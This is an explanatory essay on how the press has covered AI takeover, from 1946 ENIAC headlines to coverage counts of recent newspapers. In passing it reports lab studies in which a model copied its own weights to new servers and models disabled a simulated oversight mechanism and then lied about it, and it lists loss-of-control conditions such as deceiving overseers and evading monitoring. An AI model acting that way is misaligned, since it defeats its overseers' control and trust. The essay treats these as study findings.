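# How the press covers AI takeover and a future run by machines

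## What is being judged, and by what standard

AI takeover is a possible future in which AI systems, rather than people, hold decisive control over what happens. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this worry in the first decades of computing, and researchers, company heads and politicians now argue about it in public. Most people hear about the idea through the news. Newspapers and broadcasters also carry the opposite promise, that machines will do the work, cure the sick and make everyone richer.

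Press critics and media researchers disagree about how well news organisations cover AI takeover and a future run by machines. Many critics say the coverage is dominated by doom, but most researchers who analysed newspaper articles published before 2023 found them mildly favourable to AI. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "takeover" to mean quite different things.

### Takeover, misuse, handover and lost jobs

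In the strict sense, a takeover story is about machines that seize control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by international experts, uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions would have to hold. The systems would need to be able to make long plans, deceive their overseers, evade monitoring and perhaps copy themselves to new computers. They would also need a tendency to use those capabilities against human intentions, either because training had left them with the wrong goal or because someone had told them to. And people would have to deploy them where they could do damage, for instance with access to an energy grid or a financial system.

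Experts disagree about these steps. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree less about the present. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which AI scientists from several countries drew up, describes growing evidence for all the relevant capabilities but concludes that they are still insufficient for a loss of control. Extinction is not part of the definition of takeover, though a takeover might lead to extinction or to a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The broader term "existential risk" covers both outcomes.

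Misuse is a separate matter because people stay in charge. A criminal who uses a chatbot to attack a hospital's computers still controls the chatbot. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the safety report treats malicious use as its own category, puts loss of control under malfunctions, and puts effects on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks. A short news story about "AI dangers" can cover all three.

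The gradual handover is harder to picture. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Workers earn wages, spend them, and pay the taxes that fund the state. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US economic output. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff and human decisions lose to firms that do not. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens. All of this can happen without any machine plotting it. One objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies could spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions that might intervene. They also describe a version in which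 people remain prosperous while losing influence, and a newspaper could report every stage of that as good economic news. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two such gradual scenarios, which it contrasts with the conventional account of a rapid seizure of control.

Job losses need not involve any loss of control. A law firm can replace its junior staff with software while people still run the software, the firm and the country. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article, relays the safety report's cautious finding that total employment may not fall, although demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is declining. However, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a path from job losses to a gradual loss of control, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work and leaves them unable to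 afford basic needs. A reporter may follow that path but has to explain the steps, which the headline "Robots are taking over" above an article on warehouse redundancies does not do.

### Frames, agendas and headlines

A frame is the angle of a story, meaning what the reporter selects and stresses. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes the media scholar Robert Entman, who described framing as selecting parts of reality and making them "more salient", or more noticeable, in a text. By doing so, a writer defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy.

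The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and parameters to new servers. One reporter could present this as an attempted escape, so that the problem is a rogue machine and the remedy might be a halt to development. Another could write about lax access permissions, with better engineering as the remedy. A third, on the business pages, might describe a company whose testing is ahead of its rivals'. All three could get every fact right. Researchers often use a coarser division between benefit framing, where a story mainly presents what AI provides, and cost framing, where it mainly presents AI's harms, risks or failures.

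Agenda setting is the influence of news on which subjects people think are important, rather than on what they think about those subjects. After a month of front pages about extinction, readers might see AI as an urgent subject but remain just as divided on whether the danger is real.

Format also matters, because a news reporter is supposed to establish facts and attribute opinions to the people who hold them, while a columnist argues a case. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, openly argues a case, so it would be a mistake to treat the piece as a magazine's reporting on AI. Headlines differ from both because an editor often writes them, and many people read nothing else. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained largely that news sites had put alarming headlines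 on stories about an open letter whose most ominous passage, in the magazine's view, was "not ominous at all". Counting headlines can therefore give a different result from counting whole articles in the same newspaper.

### Three complaints about the press

The first complaint is that the press spreads panic. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, has made it most persistently. Her examples include the June 2023 cover of TIME, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY". She objects that readers get a choice between utopia and apocalypse with nothing in between, and that reporters quote warnings without saying where they come from. In her account, they come from two overlapping movements and a few very rich donors to both. The movements are the "rationality" community around the online forum LessWrong, and effective altruism, which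 applies utilitarian reasoning to charity. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* accused the American television networks of spreading panic in September 2026, when extinction warnings again filled the news. Striking examples show that alarming stories exist, but not how common they are.

The second complaint is that journalists repeat what the industry promises. Nielsen wrote *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* when he directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. He acknowledges the killer-robot stories but finds them untypical. He cites a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. "Hype" here means extravagant positive claims about a technology.

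The third complaint is the opposite, that journalists treat a serious danger as fantasy. CNN (2023) made it in its media newsletter on the day that hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. CNN noted that some major news organisations did not even carry an article about the statement on their homepages. Hashim made a similar case in *The media reckons with AGI* in December 2024. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. Hashim wrote that most journalists dismiss it as a marketing stunt, although the people building it are sincere and expect to succeed soon.

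These complaints can all be true of different outlets or different years. The CNN newsletter appeared on 30 May 2023 and the TIME cover within weeks of it, so one critic saw indifference and another saw hysteria at nearly the same time. A single story can also draw two complaints at once, because some critics see panic as a form of industry promotion. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, holds that the technology industry talked the press into doomsday coverage. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this "criti-hype", meaning alarming self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. The argument depends on motive, which is where Hashim disagrees, and motive is hard to infer from a printed article. A warning that suits a company's interests may also be right.

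### Five tests of a story

Accuracy is the least controversial test, and it covers context as well as facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which models that had been told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about it. A news story that leaves out that instruction misleads readers about the experiment, even if everything else in it is correct.

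The next test is proportion, or whether coverage gives a benefit or harm the space and prominence that its likelihood and size warrant. Two surveys of researchers show why this is hard to settle for AI. A team at University College London asked thousands of researchers to describe in their own words what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 responses named existential risk, against 10.6% for malicious use and 7.1% for jobs, and takes this as a corrective to media hype. But in a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates their median estimate of 5% and mean of 16.2%.

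The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, a startling figure for an outcome that serious, and still worry most about fraud or misinformation, which are already happening. The London team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, so a broader category of worries about control might have reached about 8%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the probability survey because he thought many questions assumed the doomers' point of view. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings produced similar answers, with medians of 5% on most and 10% on one. That addresses the objection about wording, but other sceptics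 may also have stayed away. An editor deciding how much space extinction deserves could use these results to justify either a good deal or rather little.

Independence of sources concerns who is speaking and what they stand to gain. In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt advises asking who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. Reporters should ask the same questions about people who promise benefits and about critics of the press. Hashim is grants director at Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI; Weiss-Blatt was writing a book about the panic; Jones's article appeared on the site of the campaign Pull the Plug. These interests don't prove them wrong, but they give a reporter reason to find someone who knows the subject and has less at stake.

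Another standard is whether the story explains how the harm or benefit would come about. Jones complains that journalists repeated round-number probabilities of extinction and seldom asked how extinction would happen. The three conditions for loss of control are one possible answer, and a reporter can examine them one at a time. Reporters need to ask the same question about promised benefits, because "AI will cure cancer" leaves out the mechanism just as "AI will kill us all" does.

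The last test is whether coverage states uncertainty plainly. When someone estimates the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, known in the field as p(doom), the reporter should present the estimate as one person's judgement, not as a measurement. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complains that coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". That is sometimes a failure of reporting, but when nobody has the answer, the reporter should say so.

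### Why equal numbers are not fairness

Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays, and a reporter lists three points in its favour and three against. Patients wait less, doctors save an hour a day and the hospital saves money. But staff dislike the log-in screen, the supplier answers emails slowly, and a councillor fears the machine will one day turn on its patients. Listing three points on each side makes a useful program look like a gamble. If the complaint about the log-in screen were replaced by a finding that the program misses twice as many broken bones in children as the doctors did, there would still be three points on each side, but a fair story would open with that finding.

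False balance is the related fault of giving two positions equal room when the evidence for them is unequal. The Society of Environmental Journalists credits the phrase to the framing researcher Matthew Nisbet, and reporting on climate change made it familiar. The best-known study, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories on global warming that four leading American newspapers printed between 1988 and 2002, leaving out opinion pieces and letters. Of the 340 stories that dealt with the causes of warming, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to purely natural fluctuation. Another 35.29% presented both but stressed the human contribution, which came closest to what scientists were saying. The newspapers' coverage did not differ significantly from the scientists' view in 1988 and 1989, but it did in every year from 1990 on.

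Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78.20% of the relevant newspaper stories on remedies were balanced between cautious and urgent action. The study is weaker on this point. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted the finding on causes but objected that the paper conflates what the science says with what ought to be done, a question on which people may reasonably differ. The results are also old. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 in five countries. Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate* reports that most coverage had become accurate, although several conservative newspapers did significantly worse.

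Hashim argues that the press failed to heed the climate scientists and may be repeating the mistake with AI. The parallel is only partly sound. Boykoff and Boykoff could measure bias against a scientific consensus, set out in the reports of the UN's climate panel. No such consensus exists on the likelihood of an AI takeover, and a reporter who gives serious room to both sides may simply be describing the state of opinion. False balance is possible on narrower questions. It is well documented that models have deceived overseers in laboratory tests, and a story that treats this as one opinion among others misleads its readers. So does a story that treats it as an open question whether the systems of mid-2026 could already take over the world. Whether governments should pause AI development is a different kind of question, as climate policy was, because the answer depends partly on what people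 value.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Content analysis, the method of the climate studies, means sorting a defined sample of articles by fixed rules and counting the results to describe what outlets printed. In the 2004 study, two researchers coded a trial sample separately and agreed 93% of the time, so the rules were reasonably clear. But the study also claimed that the gap between press and science had helped to hold back international action, which a count of articles cannot establish. Computers can extend counting to very large collections, for instance by scoring how positive or negative the wording is (sentiment analysis), but they make mistakes a human coder would not. For example, a cheerful report on a tumour-detecting program may score as gloomy because it contains many words like "cancer" and "death".

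In close reading, or discourse analysis, researchers examine a small set of texts for what the writers assume, whom they quote and what they leave out. This can show how a comparison with the film *The Terminator* works in a story, but not how many stories contain one. To learn how coverage affects people, researchers need experiments that randomly assign readers to different versions of a story and compare their answers afterwards. These experiments usually measure reactions to one article soon after reading, whereas real audiences take in years of news. Interviews and other studies of newsrooms can help explain why journalists write as they do.

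Checking a story's accuracy means comparing it with the record, such as the original paper, the test log, or the employment figures ten years after a forecast. This can settle whether that story was right. But researchers tend to pick stories because something looked wrong with them, so these checks don't show how many accurate stories ran on the same days.

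## Thinking machines in the newspaper archives, from the 1940s to 2016

American newspapers were writing about thinking machines in 1946, ten years before artificial intelligence became a field of research. Their archives are therefore a good place to check the common beliefs that alarm in AI coverage is new and that reporters have always tended towards it.

### The electronic brain

ENIAC was a calculating machine that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army during the Second World War. It weighed 30 tons and contained more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. The War Department showed it to reporters in Philadelphia on 14 February 1946. The mathematician Arthur Burks pressed a button, and the machine added 5,000 numbers in a second, before the reporters had looked up. It then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the shell would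 have taken to reach its target. People with desk calculators needed three days for the same job.

Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, gathered 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the computer from 1946 and 1947 and sorted the words in their headlines into nouns for the machine, adjectives that described it and verbs for what it did. The headlines repeatedly described ENIAC as a brain, a robot or a person, and as fast, intelligent, infallible or conscious. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin ran the headline "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein", and the New York Post ran "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet; But Little Else Stops 'ENIAC'".

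Few of the headlines Martin reprints sound fearful. The Los Alamos Times called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein", but in the same sentence it praised the machine for quickly doing, without mistakes, what would take a person days. Counting monster words would wrongly classify that sentence as fearful.

The people who built the machines objected early to comparisons with human thought. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told the Baltimore Sun that it spared scientists drudgery and did not replace original thought. When the London Times ran an article headlined "An Electronic Brain" in November 1946, the physicist D. R. Hartree wrote in to complain, and the newspaper printed his letter under a headline that called the term misleading. An article headlined "'Brain' Machine Makes Slowpoke of Man" quoted Alan Turing, who was designing a British computer, rejecting any notion that it could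 completely replace the human brain. Newspapers did print these objections, but sometimes under headlines that still called the machines brains.

A British government press release that same month also used this language, advertising "a New Automatic Brain". According to Martin, the Philadelphia event was held partly to answer scientists who thought ENIAC was a waste of money, and to win public funds for its successor.

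Martin believes that the headlines shaped public attitudes for decades, first by raising expectations and then by causing disillusionment when computers fell short. Martin cites surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a significant number of people still agreed that computers can think as humans do, or that electronic brains are "kind of strange and frightening". The surveys fit the theory but don't establish it, because Martin has no survey from before 1946 for comparison, and respondents had also seen films and advertisements about computers. The clippings came from inventors' papers that lawyers had assembled for a court case, and Martin assumes that they were typical. Martin gives examples of each kind of headline but no totals, and the longest list is of headlines that called ENIAC a calculator or a computer, though several of those are sensational too.

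One of the surveys suggests that attitudes toward computers changed after 1946. *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) reports that North Americans in 1970 had seen computers either as useful tools or as "awesome thinking machines". Australians about a decade later worried about losing their jobs, dehumanisation and the control computers could exercise over their lives. The comparison is between two countries, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

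The electronic brain had already become less welcome in the 1950s, when companies began putting computers in offices. In Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, the historian Charles Yood describes boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases he found in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. People worried more about losing their jobs than about the fate of humanity. The computer industry fought the electronic brain image with a public relations campaign that included testimony to Congress. Yood thinks the image slowed the spread of computers in business. But IBM had a commercial reason to keep hostile cartoons, so its boxes may hold more of them than an ordinary reader saw.

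### The perceptron, as built and as reported

On 7 July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference in Washington about the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Writers on AI still quote that sentence as a classic example of hype.

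According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), Rosenblatt demonstrated a program that imitated the planned machine on an ordinary computer, an IBM 704. Rosenblatt (1958) explained the design that summer. The perceptron had a set of sensory points, like a crude retina, with random connections to a layer of "association units". Those units fed a response unit, which could output 1 or 0. Half of the association units pushed the output towards 1 and the other half towards 0, and the half with the stronger total signal won. Active units on the winning side then gained strength faster than active units on the losing side.

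An experimenter taught the perceptron to tell squares from circles by showing it many examples of each in different positions, forcing the answer 1 for squares and 0 for circles. A new square would then tend to activate units that earlier squares had strengthened. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units on each side, trained on 100 examples of each shape, would have a 92% chance of correctly identifying a shape it had seen before and an 85% chance with a new one, compared with 50% for guessing. He reported that the computer simulations had confirmed the main predictions.

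This was a real advance. Companies already sold machines that could read printed letters, but the perceptron was new because it learned to read them, as Nagy (2011) pointed out in a talk about Rosenblatt. But the design had a serious limit, which Rosenblatt acknowledged. Without an experimenter to force its answers, the perceptron drifted towards giving the same answer to every input.

The Times properly attributed its extravagant forecast to the Navy, which was paying for the work, and Rosenblatt made extravagant claims himself. His own article opened by announcing a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", which is hard to reconcile with the training he went on to describe. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes his claim that it would be possible "in principle" to build brains that reproduced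 themselves on an assembly line and were conscious. The famous sentence in the Times did not explain how a device that could tell squares from circles would come to walk or be conscious.

The headline, "New Navy Device Learns by Doing", was fair, but the article was less careful. Coverage of ENIAC had often been the reverse, with wild headlines above more careful articles. The Navy story ran on page 25, and *We've been here before* (2024) describes it as brief and buried deep in the paper. Five days later the Times used a more excitable headline, which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* gives as "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The 1958 forecast is probably better known now than it was then.

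### Enthusiasm and disappointment

By the 1960s some reporters were examining the larger fears in detail. In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) described three fears people had about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become clever enough to push people into an inferior role, and that their neat answers would tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves. The last fear is close to what researchers now call gradual disempowerment.

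Burck dealt quickly with unemployment, but on the other two fears he consulted researchers who disagreed with one another. Herbert Simon stood by his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program regularly beat him, replied that a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how, so people would stay in charge. Burck gave both men's reasons.

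Greenberger (1967) noted in *The Computer* that public descriptions of the machine still ranged from "electronic brain" to "glorified slide rule". Researchers' promises added to the confusion. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts Marvin Minsky's 1967 prediction that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation with his 1982 admission that it was one of the hardest science had ever taken on. In 1971, on ENIAC's 25th anniversary, a New York Times reporter judged that the computer had been less useful than its supporters supposed and far less harmful than its detractors claimed.

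Interest returned in the early 1980s. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bolter (1984) wrote that researchers who had been misfits twenty years earlier were now fairly respectable, though still controversial. Time's *The Computer Moves In* quoted the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who thought the personal computer could "greatly increase the forces of both good and evil".

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) tracked the share of New York Times articles that discussed AI. The share fell as the "AI winter" of 1987, a collapse in enthusiasm for the field, began. It reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988. One article from the slump reported that the industry was cutting back because its machines could not recognise objects or reason as promised. Gloomy coverage in those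 years could therefore be about AI being too weak rather than too strong.

For the three decades before 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts of Times articles. Of these, only 40 mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977, while 247 mentioned robots. These "robots" were often guided missiles in the 1950s and spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s. The first article to raise concerns about AI and jobs appeared in the early 1980s, as did a report that a robot arm had killed a factory worker. Searching by keyword can miss earlier coverage, such as the Times's 1958 coverage of the perceptron, which used other names.

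### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how people might fail to control AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. That October the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI our biggest existential threat. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Hawking was so famous that reporters could cover his warning without having read Bostrom. The open letter whose alarming headlines annoyed Popular Science followed in January 2015.

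Sean Jones's master's thesis, *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence* (2015), is a close reading, rather than a count, of coverage in The New York Times, The Guardian, The Sydney Morning Herald and The Toronto Star. Jones found that journalists had shifted their attention from AI systems already in use to a future in which machines surpass human intelligence, possibly within 25 years. Fast and Horvitz list "doomsday" among the Times keywords most strongly associated with AI between 2010 and 2015, along with "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups".

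The Times had already reported in 2009 that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control". But those were specialists discussing their own field, whereas millions of people already knew who Hawking and Musk were. It is hard to say how much of the later coverage the two men caused, because AI was also improving quickly in those years, which gave reporters more to write about.

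### Thirty years of The New York Times

Ethan Fast, at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz, at Microsoft, started with every article the Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in total. They extracted the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 of them. They worked with paragraphs because whole articles take raters too long and single sentences often lack context.

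Three paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each paragraph from 1 to 5 on how closely it related to AI and on how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed, such as better healthcare or lost jobs. Fast and Horvitz kept only paragraphs with an average relevance score above 3 and grouped them by article. They classed an article as optimistic if its average optimism rating was above 3 and as pessimistic if it was below 3.

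Over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. Both kinds became much more common after 2009.

By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of AI was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example of this fear. It was still uncommon, with 231 mentions in 30 years. Hopes for AI in healthcare also grew. Articles became less likely to present AI as good for work and much more likely to present it as bad.

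The trend is more reliable than the exact level. Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or concern if at least one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, it found every genuine case they knew of, but about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were wrong. Requiring two votes removed these false positives but also missed 41% of the genuine cases. They don't report the same check for loss of control, but they applied one rule to all 30 years, so such errors alone are unlikely to explain a threefold rise.

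The balance of optimism is harder to interpret. Workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz also counted excitement about technical breakthroughs as optimism, so a story about a startling new program could be optimistic without mentioning a benefit to anyone. Disappointment at slow progress could count as pessimism. The measure therefore doesn't weigh benefits against harms, but it does capture something that sentiment analysis, which Garvey and Maskal later applied to Times articles, can miss.

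These findings partly explain why critics and researchers disagree. Suppose a newspaper prints 20 cheerful stories about AI and 10 gloomy ones in one year, and ten years later prints 200 cheerful ones and 100 gloomy ones. A critic who says that alarm has multiplied is right, and so is a researcher who says that coverage still favours AI by two to one.

### How far one newspaper can stand for the press

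Fast and Horvitz chose the Times because they knew of no other archive that showed how a general audience saw AI over such a long period. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, objected that the study covered only one newspaper. Their own search of five large American papers between 2009 and 2018 found 2,485 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, of which 1,475 were in the Times and only 14 in the New York Post. In the sample they read, the few articles from before 2015 were mostly positive or mixed. This agrees with Fast and Horvitz's findings, but the Times supplied all the articles in the earlier study and most of those in the later search.

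Coverage of ENIAC shows what a study of one newspaper can miss. On the day Philadelphians read about a brain that thought faster than Einstein, the Times ran the headline "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". A historian who read only the Times would conclude that the American press took ENIAC calmly. A single paper with a long archive is useful for tracing change, since its reporters write for a fairly similar audience from year to year, but it is a poor guide to tabloids, television or other countries. In Britain, for example, people also heard about mechanical intelligence in the BBC radio talks that *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016) describes.

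A newspaper archive also doesn't record what the public thinks. Fast and Horvitz used the Times as a stand-in for public opinion and tried once to check this. They trained a program on their labelled paragraphs to recognise fear of losing control, then ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. The fear became more common there too. In a sample of 100 posts they checked, 80% of the program's flags were correct. But Reddit's users don't represent the public as a whole, and some may have been discussing the same news stories.

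### Old fears and old promises

Some predictions about AI are decades old. Newspapers promised robot brains in 1946, and Fortune had written about the superior machine by 1964. People often dismiss such predictions for their age, but that is not evidence against them. Simon's chess forecast had failed by 1967, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

The perceptron had a similar history. A single-layer network could not solve some very simple problems, such as answering "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. According to IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026), researchers overcame this about 15 years after Rosenblatt's death in 1971 by adding a hidden layer, which laid the foundation for modern deep learning. The forecast described the perceptron of 1958 poorly, but much of it has come true. Computers now talk, see and write, and robots walk, though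 nobody has shown that a machine is conscious.

Old reassurances can fail in the same way. Burck reported Samuel's view that people would have to understand intelligence better to build it, and that their control would grow with their understanding. Engineers have since learned to train very capable networks without fully understanding how they work. That removes Samuel's reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that machines will take control.

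## Counting benefits and harms by hand

Fast and Horvitz paid workers to rate single paragraphs from one newspaper. Many later researchers took a smaller sample from several newspapers and had a few trained students read whole articles. The work is slow, so the samples are small and the articles are often years old when the results appear. But a trained reader can judge an article as a whole and record whom it quotes.

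### How an article becomes a number

Researchers first decide which articles to include, because a search for "artificial intelligence" finds many that mention it only in passing. Han Çelik (2024), in *Media's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, found 951 articles in three American newspapers and kept the 166 that discussed the subject in some depth.

The next step is a codebook, a list of questions with a fixed set of answers. Suppose a newspaper reports that a hospital's new program finds tumours sooner but makes more mistakes on patients with dark skin. A coder would record a medical benefit and a problem of bias, then decide whether the article as a whole stresses the benefit or the harm. The first two answers are nearly mechanical, but sensible people could disagree about which side the article stresses.

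To measure how often coders agree, researchers have two or more of them read some of the same articles separately. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers that match, but this can be misleading. For example, two coders might sort 100 articles into benefit-led and harm-led, and agree on 90. If the articles divide evenly, guessing would produce about 50 matches, so 90 is impressive. But if 90% of the articles are benefit-led, two people who guessed "benefit" nine times out of ten would agree on about 82 anyway.

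Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce. In the first case it is 1 − 10/50, or 0.80. In the second it is 1 − 10/18, or about 0.44, even though the coders matched equally often. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually regard 0.80 as good.

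Other formulas are more lenient. Chuan and colleagues reported an average agreement of 0.8 for their three coders, using a measure by Perreault and Leigh that adjusts for chance based on the number of categories and ignores how often coders use each one. That measure would give both pairs of imaginary coders 0.89. An agreement score of 0.8 can therefore mean different things in different papers.

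High agreement shows only that coders applied the rules in the same way. If the rule were to record every mention of a robot as a harm, they could agree perfectly and produce a useless result.

### Three newspapers in the year before ChatGPT

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, applied this method to The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. They took the articles from 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2022 that a newspaper database listed with artificial intelligence as a main subject, and kept the 208 that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded these articles on 40 variables, with alpha scores generally above 0.80.

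Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and harms in 37%. In the other 17%, neither dominated or neither appeared. About a third of the articles were completely one-sided, with 18% mentioning only benefits and 15% only harms.

The sample ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it contains nothing about the chatbots through which most people now know AI. It also comes from a quiet period between a 2019 peak in the three newspapers' AI coverage and a surge in 2023. Vicsek and colleagues suspect that the later coverage devoted more space to catastrophe, which studies of much larger collections could test.

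The study defined "costs" broadly. The most common cost was that AI did not work very well, which came up in 53% of the articles. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27%, bias and inequality in 25%, and surveillance or privacy in 20%. An article that called a program clumsy counted towards the same total as one that called it dangerous, so the figure of 37% does not measure fear. As for benefits, 57% of articles described AI that was fast, capable or working well, 29% mentioned economic benefits, 25% improvements to people's lives and 16% medical benefits.

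The kind of fear that critics complain about was rare. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, which surprised Vicsek and colleagues because such predictions were prominent in the 2010s. Some articles welcomed AI's slow progress because it let people keep their jobs. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A wider category, for unforeseen risks or technology escaping its makers' control, applied to 9%. This was the codebook's closest category to AI takeover, but it also covered unexpected side effects of any size.

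Extravagant promises were also rare. Vicsek and colleagues define hype as grand positive language combined with rising coverage, so extravagant fears don't count. Most articles contained neither hype language nor its opposite, the language of disappointment, which was the more common of the two. In July 2021, for instance, the Times looked back at IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer, as a lesson in the dangers of hype. Hype language often took up only a sentence or two and was connected to someone in the industry with a stake in the product. The Wall Street Journal was the most favourable of the three papers, but it also ran articles attacking AI hype.

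The newspapers were more hopeful about the future than about the present. Among articles that dealt only with the present, harms dominated in 48% and benefits in 39%. Benefits led overall because of the articles that also looked ahead. About 41% of all articles compared the present with the future, and the vast majority of those expected at least some improvement.

One weakness is that the sample mixes reporting with opinion. The passages that Vicsek and colleagues quote include one from a Washington Post opinion column, whose writer wondered whether people "finally have spawned something we cannot govern", and one from an essay in which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, argued a case. A count of news reports alone might have produced different results.

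### How much depends on the choice of newspapers

The Wall Street Journal supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and its coverage was very different from that of the other two newspapers. The first three rows below show the figures Vicsek and colleagues report for each newspaper. The last row is a simple average of the three, so each newspaper counts equally.

| | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
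|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 48 | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58.0% | 27.0% |
| All articles together | 208 | 45.7% | 37.0% |
| Average of the three papers | – | 41.8% | 40.1% |

The same coded articles give different results depending on how they are counted. Counting every article equally gives benefits a lead of about 9 percentage points, and counting every newspaper equally reduces that lead to about 2 points. Without the Journal, harms lead by 46% to 34%.

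Which of the three to use depends on the question. Counting articles shows what a typical AI article in these papers was like. Counting newspapers shows how a typical elite newspaper treated AI, although three newspapers is a very small sample. To learn what the public read, a researcher would have to weight each article by its number of readers, and even then the result would leave out television, tabloids and local papers.

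The original lead is also only 95 articles to 77, so moving nine articles from one group to the other would produce a tie. At an alpha of 0.80, two coders would put about 26 of the 208 articles in different groups. Many of those disagreements would cancel out, but a result this close does not support strong claims about the press in either direction.

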